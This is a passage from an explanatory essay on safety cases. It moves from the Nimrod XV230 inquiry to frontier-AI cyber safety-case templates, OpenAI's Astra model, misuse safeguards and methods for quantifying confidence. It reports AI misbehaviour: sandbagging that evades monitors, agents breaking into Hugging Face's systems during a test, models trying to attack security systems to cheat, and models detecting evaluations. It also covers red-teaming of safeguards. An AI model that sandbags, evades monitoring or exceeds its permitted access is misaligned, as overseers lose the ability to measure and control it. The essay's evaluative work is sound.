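A fire needs fuel and a source of ignition, and it has to go unchecked, so any one of N2, N3 and N4 would have been a good reason to accept N1, with the other two as backups. But all three claims failed together, because the safety case described an aircraft that differed from the real one in how it was built, how crews flew it and how it had aged.

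D2 is the same kind of gap as the unexamined third route in the invented example of model M. Nobody had considered whether fuel could reach the bay from that valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could overflow during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage.

Aircrew already knew when they used the duct, and mechanics already knew how often the couplings leaked, so no new research was needed. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, their home base, took no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton.

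### How an unfinished case got signed off

BAE's analysts listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. When they handed over their work, H73 was still marked "Open" and "Unclassified". Overall, BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, often with only a vague note that further work was needed.

Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off happened "during a PowerPoint session on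 a warm afternoon".

That left the project team to deal with the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, later said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

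He criticised all three organisations severely, but he thought one assumption had undermined the whole process. Nearly everyone involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who think they already know the answer treat a safety case as a matter of writing it down, and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half of those 30 years, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. A fire that needs an unlucky combination of events may also take decades to happen, so a long record without one is likely even if the hazard exists.

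### "Paper safety" and the risk case

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning that people produced documents about safety and neglected safety itself. He thought this was common across military safety cases and listed twelve faults. Consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether a team had followed the process, but not whether its argument was any good. Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector testified that bringing in outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

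Haddon-Cave also criticised the diagrams. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort. He also thought that GSN could become self-fulfilling, because its top goal is that the system is safe and everything below is there to support it. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose six-step method many authors use to build GSN arguments, had warned in 2008 that people are easily "dazzled" by complex, coloured charts and that nobody can judge an argument by counting its nodes. He also described how a neat diagram can hide problems. An author can draw a goal that all identified hazards have been dealt with and point to the hazard log as the solution. For the Nimrod, such a diagram would have pointed to a log in which 40% of the entries were open.

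Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep the method but rename it the "risk case", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. A risk case would be "succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite". The armed forces or their regulator would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He proposed defining it as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British legal standard. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had advised him that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed, which would have required an author to show H73 clearly.

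On 16 December 2009 the Defence Secretary accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. The four he rejected included the new name. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records the ministry's reason, which was that changing the name would add confusion and the ministry could achieve the intent without doing so. The ministry accepted most of the substance, with changes. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own each case, but the ministry gave ownership to the senior officers responsible for flying the aircraft. Manufacturers would still supply the initial case for the design.

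So the ministry rejected the label more than the reform. It is less clear whether the reform worked. The audit panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the cases had become shorter. *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)* (Atherton, 2014) describes rules under which the responsible officer must personally declare, on the basis of the safety case, that the risks are tolerable. If the officer withdraws the declaration, flying stops. This at least makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has read the reports. The wording has changed less. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205* still requires a case that the aircraft is "safe to operate and operated safely", alongside the test for risk that Haddon-Cave preferred.

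### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem has a more basic cause than careless work. In papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She advises having analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead, an approach that outside reviewers of one AI company's safety case later adopted.

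*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out two more of her criticisms: teams write the case after the design is finished, too late to influence it, and they treat it as a paperwork exercise. All three criticisms apply to the Nimrod safety case. The team that wrote it started more than 30 years after XV230 entered service and already believed the aircraft was safe.

Some engineers doubt that the safety-case format is to blame. In a 2014 email discussion, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin (2014), in a reply on *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft, where the rules are more prescriptive, do not suffer from the same bias. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same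 argument for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer had seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. This is one person's impression, and it concerns reviewers, whereas Leveson's argument applies at least as much to the people who write safety cases. The Nimrod case does not settle the question either, because QinetiQ had not read the reports and so could hardly have been biased by them.

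Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, say that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that teams write a safety case only at the end of development. But they call confirmation bias a credible risk.

Hawkins has since proposed a way to reduce it. The safety case's writer drafts one layer of claims, then looks for reasons they might be wrong and deals with those before drafting the next layer. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the team updates it as the system changes. In his example of an insulin pump, the team tests the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" rather than setting out to defend it. He also separates the argument about hazards from arguments about how far to trust the evidence, so that a reader can find the hazards without reading the rest.

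The two sides are now quite close, since both want somebody to hunt for faults. They differ on whether that person can also build the argument for safety. Hawkins's method relies on the people writing a safety case to challenge their own claims at every layer, and a team that was sure of the answer could go through his stages as mechanically as the Nimrod team went through theirs. Independent reviewers are the main protection against that, provided they read the case.

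### Do safety cases work?

Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fleet's fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His conclusion about XV230 is convincing, given how easily the errors could have been found, but it doesn't show that the method usually produces good safety cases.

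More broadly, Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver, though they add that the same question is unanswered for most other safety activities. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) in a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. These examples show that the method is practicable in many industries, but not whether it made systems safer than another method would have. Habli and colleagues cite the same three authors' 2017 report, *Understanding What it Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, as a source for the many benefits that supporters claim. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about how safety experts saw the benefits and difficulties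 of assurance cases.

The usual argument for graphical notation is that readers understand a diagram more easily than prose. The Military Aviation Authority plausibly argues that readers of a long written case can get lost in its cross-references, and that a table of claims, arguments and evidence makes the hierarchy hard to see. Kelly's warning that diagrams dazzle people is also plausible. Both are judgements from experience, and they conflict. To choose between them, researchers would have to give comparable groups of readers the same flawed argument, as a graph for one group and as prose for the other, then count the flaws each group found. Asking readers which version they preferred would not be enough, because they might well prefer a diagram that gave them false confidence.

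Accident records are unlikely to settle soon whether safety cases improve safety. Serious accidents are rare, and the ones that safety cases prevent don't appear in the records. Governments also tend to change many things at once after a disaster. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence created a new regulator, made named officers personally responsible for risks to life, rewrote its rules and set up a new error-reporting system. If British military flying became safer afterwards, better safety cases would be only one possible reason.

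## The UK AI Security Institute's template for a cyberattack case

A company about to release a new AI model relies mostly on tests, because it lacks the decades of records that the Nimrod's safety case could have been checked against. If a model does badly at hacking exercises, the company concludes that the model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out that reasoning as a CAE graph, the first detailed one for a frontier model. The paper came from researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It describes a hypothetical system, so a developer would have to supply the test results.

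The template uses an inability argument because this is the simplest kind and because developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. It covers cyberattacks because researchers understood those risks fairly well.

### From the top-level claim to an attacker

The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. It rests on a separate claim for each risk area, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the template develops only the one about cyberattacks (C1.1). These claims support the top-level claim only if the developer has identified every major risk area and the combined risk is also acceptable. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit because they think nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable estimate of risk. Someone outside the case has to decide how much risk is acceptable, after weighing the system's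 benefits.

C1.1 divides into conventional attacks (C2.1), which use techniques that people already understand and observe, and novel attacks (C2.2), which use methods nobody knows yet. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, describing each as a risk model with an attacker, a method and a target. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from someone with no technical skill, such as a disgruntled worker, to a state that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The AI system gives an attacker "uplift" if it makes them as effective as someone in a higher tier.

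In the paper's example risk model, a "technical non-expert" tries to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare. A cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up, has one to three years of professional experience. Claim C3.1 is that the system cannot raise the data analyst to the apprentice's level or beyond.

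Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for the system and for people, and that the system will help weak attackers before strong ones. Neither assumption is certain. A model could be useless to a data analyst who doesn't understand its answers but still save a skilled team months of work. The definition of uplift also doesn't account for quantity. A system that let an apprentice attack a thousand targets instead of ten would not move the apprentice up a tier. Goemans and colleagues ask for further research on this.

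### From an attacker to a test score

Reworded and shortened, the branch under C3.1 looks like this:

```
Claim C3.1: The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert at finding
            and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
    Argument A3: scores on proxy tasks indicate real ability.
    Side-warrant C4.x: the tasks and score limits are adequate.
        Claim C5.1: The tasks predict success in real attacks.
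        Claim C5.2: The limits match the tiers of attacker.
    Claim C4.1: The system stays under the limit at finding flaws.
        Side-warrant C6.x: the ways of testing cover this risk.
        Claim C6.1: It does so in automated tests with human help.
            Claim C7.1: It scored under the limit.
                Evidence: test results
                Evidence E7.1: independent review of the results
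            Side-warrant C7.x: the tests brought out its full ability.
                Claim C8.1: The testers tried hard enough.
                Claim C8.2: The system was not sandbagging.
    Claim C4.2: The system stays under the limit at exploiting flaws.
        (supported in the same way as C4.1)
```

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a string of text hidden in a practice target. Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the flaw-finding tasks, apprentices solve 40%, and the developer sets the limit at 40%. If the system scores 22%, C7.1 is true. Inferring C3.1 from C7.1 requires several more claims, all of which must be true.

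C5.1 requires that a system which fails the exercises would also fail against a real power company. The developer can support this with experiments or expert opinion. For C5.2, the developer needs to know how well real people in each tier perform, ideally from experiments. But volunteers may give up sooner than a criminal would, so a trial of people working with the system can understate how much it helps them. Goemans and colleagues say that the lack of good data like this makes inability cases less credible.

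C6.x concerns how attackers would use the system. An attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the system and get better results than by chatting with it, so a trial that used only a chat window would miss part of the danger. The template therefore allows for fully automated tests, automated tests in which a person can give hints, and trials with human users.

C7.x is about elicitation. The effort required depends on the attacker, with less needed for a data analyst with $1,000 than for a state. At the most demanding standard, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a later example, from biology, of how much elicitation can matter. The Astra model scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model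 had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. A tester who relied only on the first score would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability.

To check for sandbagging (C8.2), testers can train the system on worked solutions, which should make it hard to hide an ability it already has. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deceive testers this way.

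The claims in the graph are either true or false, although the paper suggests giving them probabilities, which later researchers tried.

### The defeaters in the template

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters and suggest answers to most of them.

| Defeater | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| D2.1: Novel attacks do harm before monitoring catches them | Left to the full case |
| D2.2: Developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product | Left to the full case |
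| D3.1: Governments keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| D5.1: Testers have a motive to pick tasks the system does badly on | Outside checks on the choice of tasks |
| D5.2: Combined scores miss how skills work together | Outside checks, or a shared standard for tasks |
| D8.1: Others find better ways to use the system and keep them quiet | Set lower score limits |
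| D8.2: Extra training fails to bring out an ability, for instance because attackers have better data | Set lower score limits |
| D8.3: A sudden jump in ability lets a scheming system evade the extra training | Watch how ability grows across related models |

A lower limit gives the developer a margin. If the developer set the limit at 30% in the invented example, attackers could raise the system's score by ten percentage points before it reached the apprentices' level. This answer is reasonable while a model is weak but gets harder to use as scores rise. D5.1 is the same danger Leveson saw in safety cases generally, and a lower limit does little to reduce it if the developer also chooses the tasks.

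### The missing argument under C2.2

The branch for novel attacks is much shorter:

```
Claim C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    Evidence E2.1: monitoring of the system, its uses and new threats
    Evidence E2.2: a procedure for revising the safety case
    Evidence E2.3: a procedure for taking the system offline
```

Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim for resting directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The step from the evidence to the claim is far from straightforward, because all three pieces of evidence concern what the developer will do after something goes wrong. They could all be sound while the system was helping someone invent a new kind of attack.

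They could support at most the weaker claim that the developer will stop novel attacks before those attacks do unacceptable harm. That claim needs at least three sub-claims: monitoring will detect a new attack early, the developer will be able to withdraw the system in time, and the developer will be willing to do so. D2.1 attacks the first of these and D2.2 the third. The second is false for any system whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies. The published graph contains none of these sub-claims, so a reviewer could confirm that the monitoring plan exists without asking whether it would work fast enough.

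The gap matters more because C2.2 has to cover whatever the developer failed to think of. Under the definitions Goemans and colleagues give, an attack that researchers have described but nobody has yet observed is neither conventional nor novel, although they treat it as a logical truth that every attack is one or the other. Once someone writes out the missing argument, this half of the case also depends on the developer's response, so it is no longer about inability and is closer to a control argument.

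### How rising ability overtook the case

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warned that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger level. Results then approached that level quickly. In late 2023, models completed 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025 the figure was 50%, and one model had completed tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Both also completed a simulated attack on a company network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack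 tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's ranking of dangerous abilities. A model reaches it for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra was at this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra was. It released the model two days later.

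The tests the template relied on had stopped being useful by then. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag suite because models were scoring close to the maximum. In a supervised trial, Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts who watched were not allowed to give it ideas.

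Irregular, an outside testing company, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This offers some reassurance about Astra's reliability as an attacker, but it cannot save an inability argument, because one success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Elicitation has also become harder. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. The difference hardly matters for a model that fails nearly everything, but it is decisive for one near the limit. C8.2 is also less secure than it was in 2024. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A developer can therefore no longer assume that a leading model is unable to sandbag,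 though this result is not evidence that Astra does so of its own accord.

Astra's result leaves the status of C2.2 less clear. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either part of the definition. The second part covers new kinds of attack, but the published evidence mostly concerns the first.

### Arguing from safeguards

If a model can help people cause harm, its developer has to argue that they won't be able to use it that way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical assistant that would give novices real help. Its top-level claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.

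The developer first hires a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It then estimates how much those delays would put off real attackers. If $N$ novices might attempt an attack, $w(t)$ is the distribution of the time they are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is their chance of success after time $t$, the calculation is roughly:

$$\text{extra successful attacks} = N \int w(t)\,\bigl[p_{\text{guarded}}(t) - p_{\text{without}}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

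Suppose 200 novices would each spend three months on an attack. Without the assistant 1% succeed, with an unguarded assistant 6% would, and with a guarded one 1.5% would, because they spend most of their time hunting for ways past the safeguards. The unguarded assistant adds ten successful attacks and the guarded one adds one. The developer multiplies that by the harm an attack does and compares the result with the threshold. (These figures are invented.)

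The calculation is trustworthy only if the red team is at least as skilled and motivated as the novices and makes similar requests. The safeguards must also keep working, so Clymer and colleagues require the developer to continue testing after release and fix any weakness within about a month. The developer must also estimate how much risk could build up in that month if the safeguards suddenly failed. C2.2 lacked this kind of reasoning about speed.

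Their example still contains the inability claim that the assistant is dangerous only through the help it gives novices in one particular way. Astra is too capable for that claim to hold. OpenAI also considers well-funded attackers, and it has to guard against the model attacking systems on its own initiative. Other OpenAI agents did this earlier in 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The release argument for Astra therefore combines safeguards against misuse with monitoring of the model's actions and evidence that it behaves as intended.

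The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four outside companies tested the full safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with building attacks, then worked to block them. In tests where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, the predecessor tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that such results do not establish how Astra will behave elsewhere, partly because models can detect when someone is testing them.

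### What survives of the template

Developers still need risk models, but they now have to start with the most severe outcomes instead of the easiest attacks. Goemans and colleagues started with the easiest attacks because an inability claim would fail there first. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends starting with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure. That makes sense once a model can carry out the easy attacks, because safeguards then have to prevent the worst outcomes.

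Capability tests still help developers decide which kind of argument a model needs. OpenAI's tests of Astra led it to strengthen its safeguards and pause parts of the model's development. The pause is evidence against D2.2 because the company accepted a real setback, but the evidence is modest because suspending work on an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing a product that customers depend on. The questions about elicitation also apply to safeguards. A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that its red team tried as hard as attackers would, just as the template required it to show that testers had brought out the model's full ability.

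Inability arguments still work for weaker models and in other areas. OpenAI used one for the Critical level in biology, which covers help with creating highly dangerous new threats. Astra scored below the warning threshold on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that the model did not need the strictest safeguards in biology. On the test of predicting how well altered viruses can be packaged, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes that threshold as preliminary and found the other three difficult to set. C5.2 is therefore the first claim to examine in that argument, particularly because this score was so close to the threshold.

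## Putting probabilities on the cyberattack case

Nobody can be certain of any claim in the AI Security Institute's template, so a board deciding on a release may reasonably ask how likely the top-level claim is to be true. To estimate this probability, a reviewer assigns one to each item at the bottom of the graph and combines them step by step up to the top. Carlsmith did this with a chain of six premises. A safety case can have dozens of claims joined in different ways, and the result depends heavily on how the reviewer thinks they are joined.

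### Rules for combining confidence

Suppose a claim needs ten premises and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, so that learning one was false would not change the reviewer's view of the others, the reviewer can multiply:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Premises in a safety case are seldom independent, because the same staff, tools and assumptions lie behind many of them. A reviewer who does not know how they depend on one another can still work out the limits. Each premise carries 5% of doubt. At worst, no two premises ever fail together, so the ten doubts add up to 50% and the reviewer can be only 50% sure of the claim. At best, the ten doubts are really one doubt, and the figure is 95%. If $p_i$ is the confidence in premise $i$, the general rule is:

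$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all premises true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The same ten judgements are therefore compatible with a coin toss and with near certainty.

Not every step in an argument is a list of requirements. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) choose the rule for combining confidence according to why a claim has several sub-claims. The table applies their rules to three sub-claims in which a reviewer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

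| How the sub-claims support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the last | Multiply, using conditional figures | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, dependence unknown | Take the highest | At least 90% |
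| Each supports the whole claim, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(The 76% assumes that the reviewer is 89% sure of the second sub-claim if the first is true, and 95% sure of the third if both are.)

The averaging rule is correct when exactly one of several situations will arise and each sub-claim covers one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest it for arguments that go through a system's hazards. But suppose a system has 20 hazards and, for each one, a reviewer is 90% sure that the engineers have dealt with it. The average is 90%, which roughly measures how much of the risk they have removed. A claim that no hazard remains requires them to have dealt with all 20, and the chance of that is about 12% if the judgements are independent.

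### Branches that share a cause of failure

If one branch of an argument is too weak, the author can add another that supports the same claim in a different way. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing makes a reviewer 95% sure that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis makes the reviewer 90% sure of the same thing. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% times 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

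They then multiply this figure by the reviewer's confidence in a side-warrant that the two methods are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result drops to just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Adding a favourable analysis should not make the claim less credible. It does so here because the multiplication gives the claim no support if the side-warrant is false, even though the testing would still provide some. If the reviewer instead gives the claim a 95% probability in that case, the overall figure is about 99%.

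A shared cause of failure does more damage. In the cyberattack template, the claim that a model stays under the limit could rest on automated tests and also on trials with human users. Suppose that each leaves a 10% doubt, so that two independent branches would leave 1%. Now suppose that half of each doubt comes from the possibility that the model is sandbagging, which would spoil both. Let $s$ be the chance of the shared cause, and $q$ the chance that a branch fails for some reason of its own when the shared cause is absent. The doubt about the claim is then:

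$$s + (1 - s)\,q^2 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053$$

So the extra branch halves the doubt, where independent branches would have cut it to a tenth. Further branches with the same weakness add almost nothing, because no number of them can raise confidence above 95%. A developer in this position would do better to investigate sandbagging than to run a third kind of test. (The figures are invented.)

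### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. It is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. For each node, an analyst fills in a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it, and software calculates the remaining probabilities. Sandbagging would be a single node with arrows to both kinds of test, so the network would count that doubt only once.

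Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a program and the procedure that decides whether it passes its tests both depend on the program's specification. With their made-up inputs, a program that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct, but a faulty program would also pass 33% of the time. The confidence is high mostly because the inputs made the program about 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tested it. A manager who saw only the 99.5% would not know how weak the tests were. If the analyst first checks that the specification is testable, the chance of a faulty program passing falls to 13%.

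Nobody can produce such a network automatically from an argument graph, because the graph does not record these dependencies. An analyst has to think of them and then supply all the tables.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer who lacks evidence leave some belief uncommitted, for instance by assigning 60% to a claim being true, 10% to its being false and 30% to neither. The "belief" in the claim is then 60%, and its "plausibility" is 90%, the level belief would reach if all the uncommitted part went in the claim's favour. An ordinary probability would not distinguish this reviewer from one with plenty of conflicting evidence. The theory also has a rule for combining several sources, but the original version assumes that they are independent, and researchers have proposed many replacements. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the approach a poor fit for an argument whose logic someone has already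 checked.

### Methods that gave implausible answers

Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested how far to trust such calculations. The two NASA researchers reviewed twelve techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own examples and then changed the inputs, keeping the original rules and weights to avoid any charge of misusing the method. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. The researchers could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third had an example that was not suited to variation.

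One of their examples has 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about a single hazard with strong evidence that the engineers had failed to eliminate it, confidence in the whole system fell only from 80% to 77%. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as one big hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and confidence dropped to 8%. Another technique put the safety of a system at 89% when the analyst was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still at 86% when the analyst was only 0.1% sure.

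In the oddest example, a questionnaire is used to judge a hazard log. One of the questions is whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who have a long record of incompetence but have attended the training and check each other's work. Their record counts as information, so the answer is yes, and the log gets a very high rating.

A technique that fails on a counterexample may still work well most of the time, but the inventors had offered little evidence that theirs did. Apart from worked examples, Graydon and Holloway found only an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody could justify relying on these techniques to decide whether a critical system should go into service, though they did not blame probability theory itself. Many practitioners seem to agree. *Assessing confidence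 in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged an argument sound, so a claim that nobody believes, such as the completeness of that list of hazards, would never reach the calculation. This answers the extreme cases well but helps less when every claim is just credible enough to pass, as with the 20 hazards at 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their earlier rules, multiplying confidence and adding doubts, for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument. They support their new rules with worked examples. Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that different assessors reach similar figures and that systems with high figures have fewer accidents, and worked examples cannot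 show either.

### Filling in the branch on novel attacks

In 2025 Steve Barrett and five colleagues, working in a taskforce run by the organisation Arcadia Impact, tried the earlier rules on the cyberattack template. They chose claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, which Goemans and colleagues had left resting directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supplies an argument for it. If the developer can detect a new type of attack and withdraw the system within seven days, and no such attack does more than $1 billion of damage in that time, the risk is acceptable. The part about speed looks like this, with an illustrative probability for each item:

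```
Claim C2.2.1: The developer detects a novel type of attack and takes
              the system offline within 7 days.
    Side-warrant (0.8): the three stages follow without delay.
    Claim C2.2.1.1: Monitoring detects every novel attack in 1 day.
        Evidence (0.6), with a side-warrant (0.8)
            D1: Some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks.
    Claim C2.2.1.2: Staff revise the safety case within 5 days.
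        Evidence (0.9), with a side-warrant (0.9)
    Claim C2.2.1.3: The developer withdraws the system in 1 more day.
        Evidence (0.8): a successful test of the shutdown plan
        Side-warrant (0.7): the test was realistic.
            D2: Under commercial pressure, managers may ignore the plan.
```

This improves on the template because a reviewer who doubts that managers would shut down a product can now challenge a specific claim.

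The numbers came out badly. Multiplying all seven gives 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the more cautious rule gives a confidence of zero. (The paper describes that rule as assuming independence, which is a slip, since the bound holds however the claims depend on one another.) The team then worked backwards. To be 95% sure of C2.2.1, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven items:

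$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

With 50 items, the requirement would be 99.9%. Barrett's team thought even 99.3% would be extremely hard to justify for a claim about how executives will behave in an emergency, and this was a small part of a much larger case.

Part of the problem is that the rules penalise thoroughness. Every uncertain claim an author adds lowers the total, even if it only states something the argument had already assumed. Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets a reviewer raise the result by hand to compensate, but the adjustment is a matter of opinion. The argument is also stricter than the claim it supports, because it sets three separate deadlines and the claim requires only that the developer finish within a week. If staff revised the safety case in two days, the developer could take four days to detect the attack and still finish on time. Multiplying the chances of meeting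 the three deadlines therefore understates the chance of meeting the overall one.

Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their newer rules to this example. They concluded that multiplication is the right rule here after all, because each stage builds on the one before. They got about 22% for the three stages, before allowing for the side-warrant about delays. The result was still low because the inputs were low. With a 60% figure for the monitoring evidence, no rule for required claims could have produced a high result.

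### A panel of language models

The figures in the fragment were only illustrations. Someone would have to estimate them for a real case, and experts might disagree widely about how likely managers are to obey a shutdown plan. Forecasters often handle such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett's team lacked the time and access to assemble human experts, so it used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

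The software gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst, and a setting that made the answers more varied. The copies answered in up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

To check the method, the team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known answers and all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's users, meaning that events it rated at 70%, for example, came closer to happening 70% of the time. This was despite the users having later information, in some cases by more than six months. The panel also seemed to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though the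 evidence fell just short of the usual statistical standard.

That is encouraging, but calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 40% of such questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which ones will. The panel's answers were less extreme than those of the website's users, so some of its advantage may have come from caution.

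The team then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
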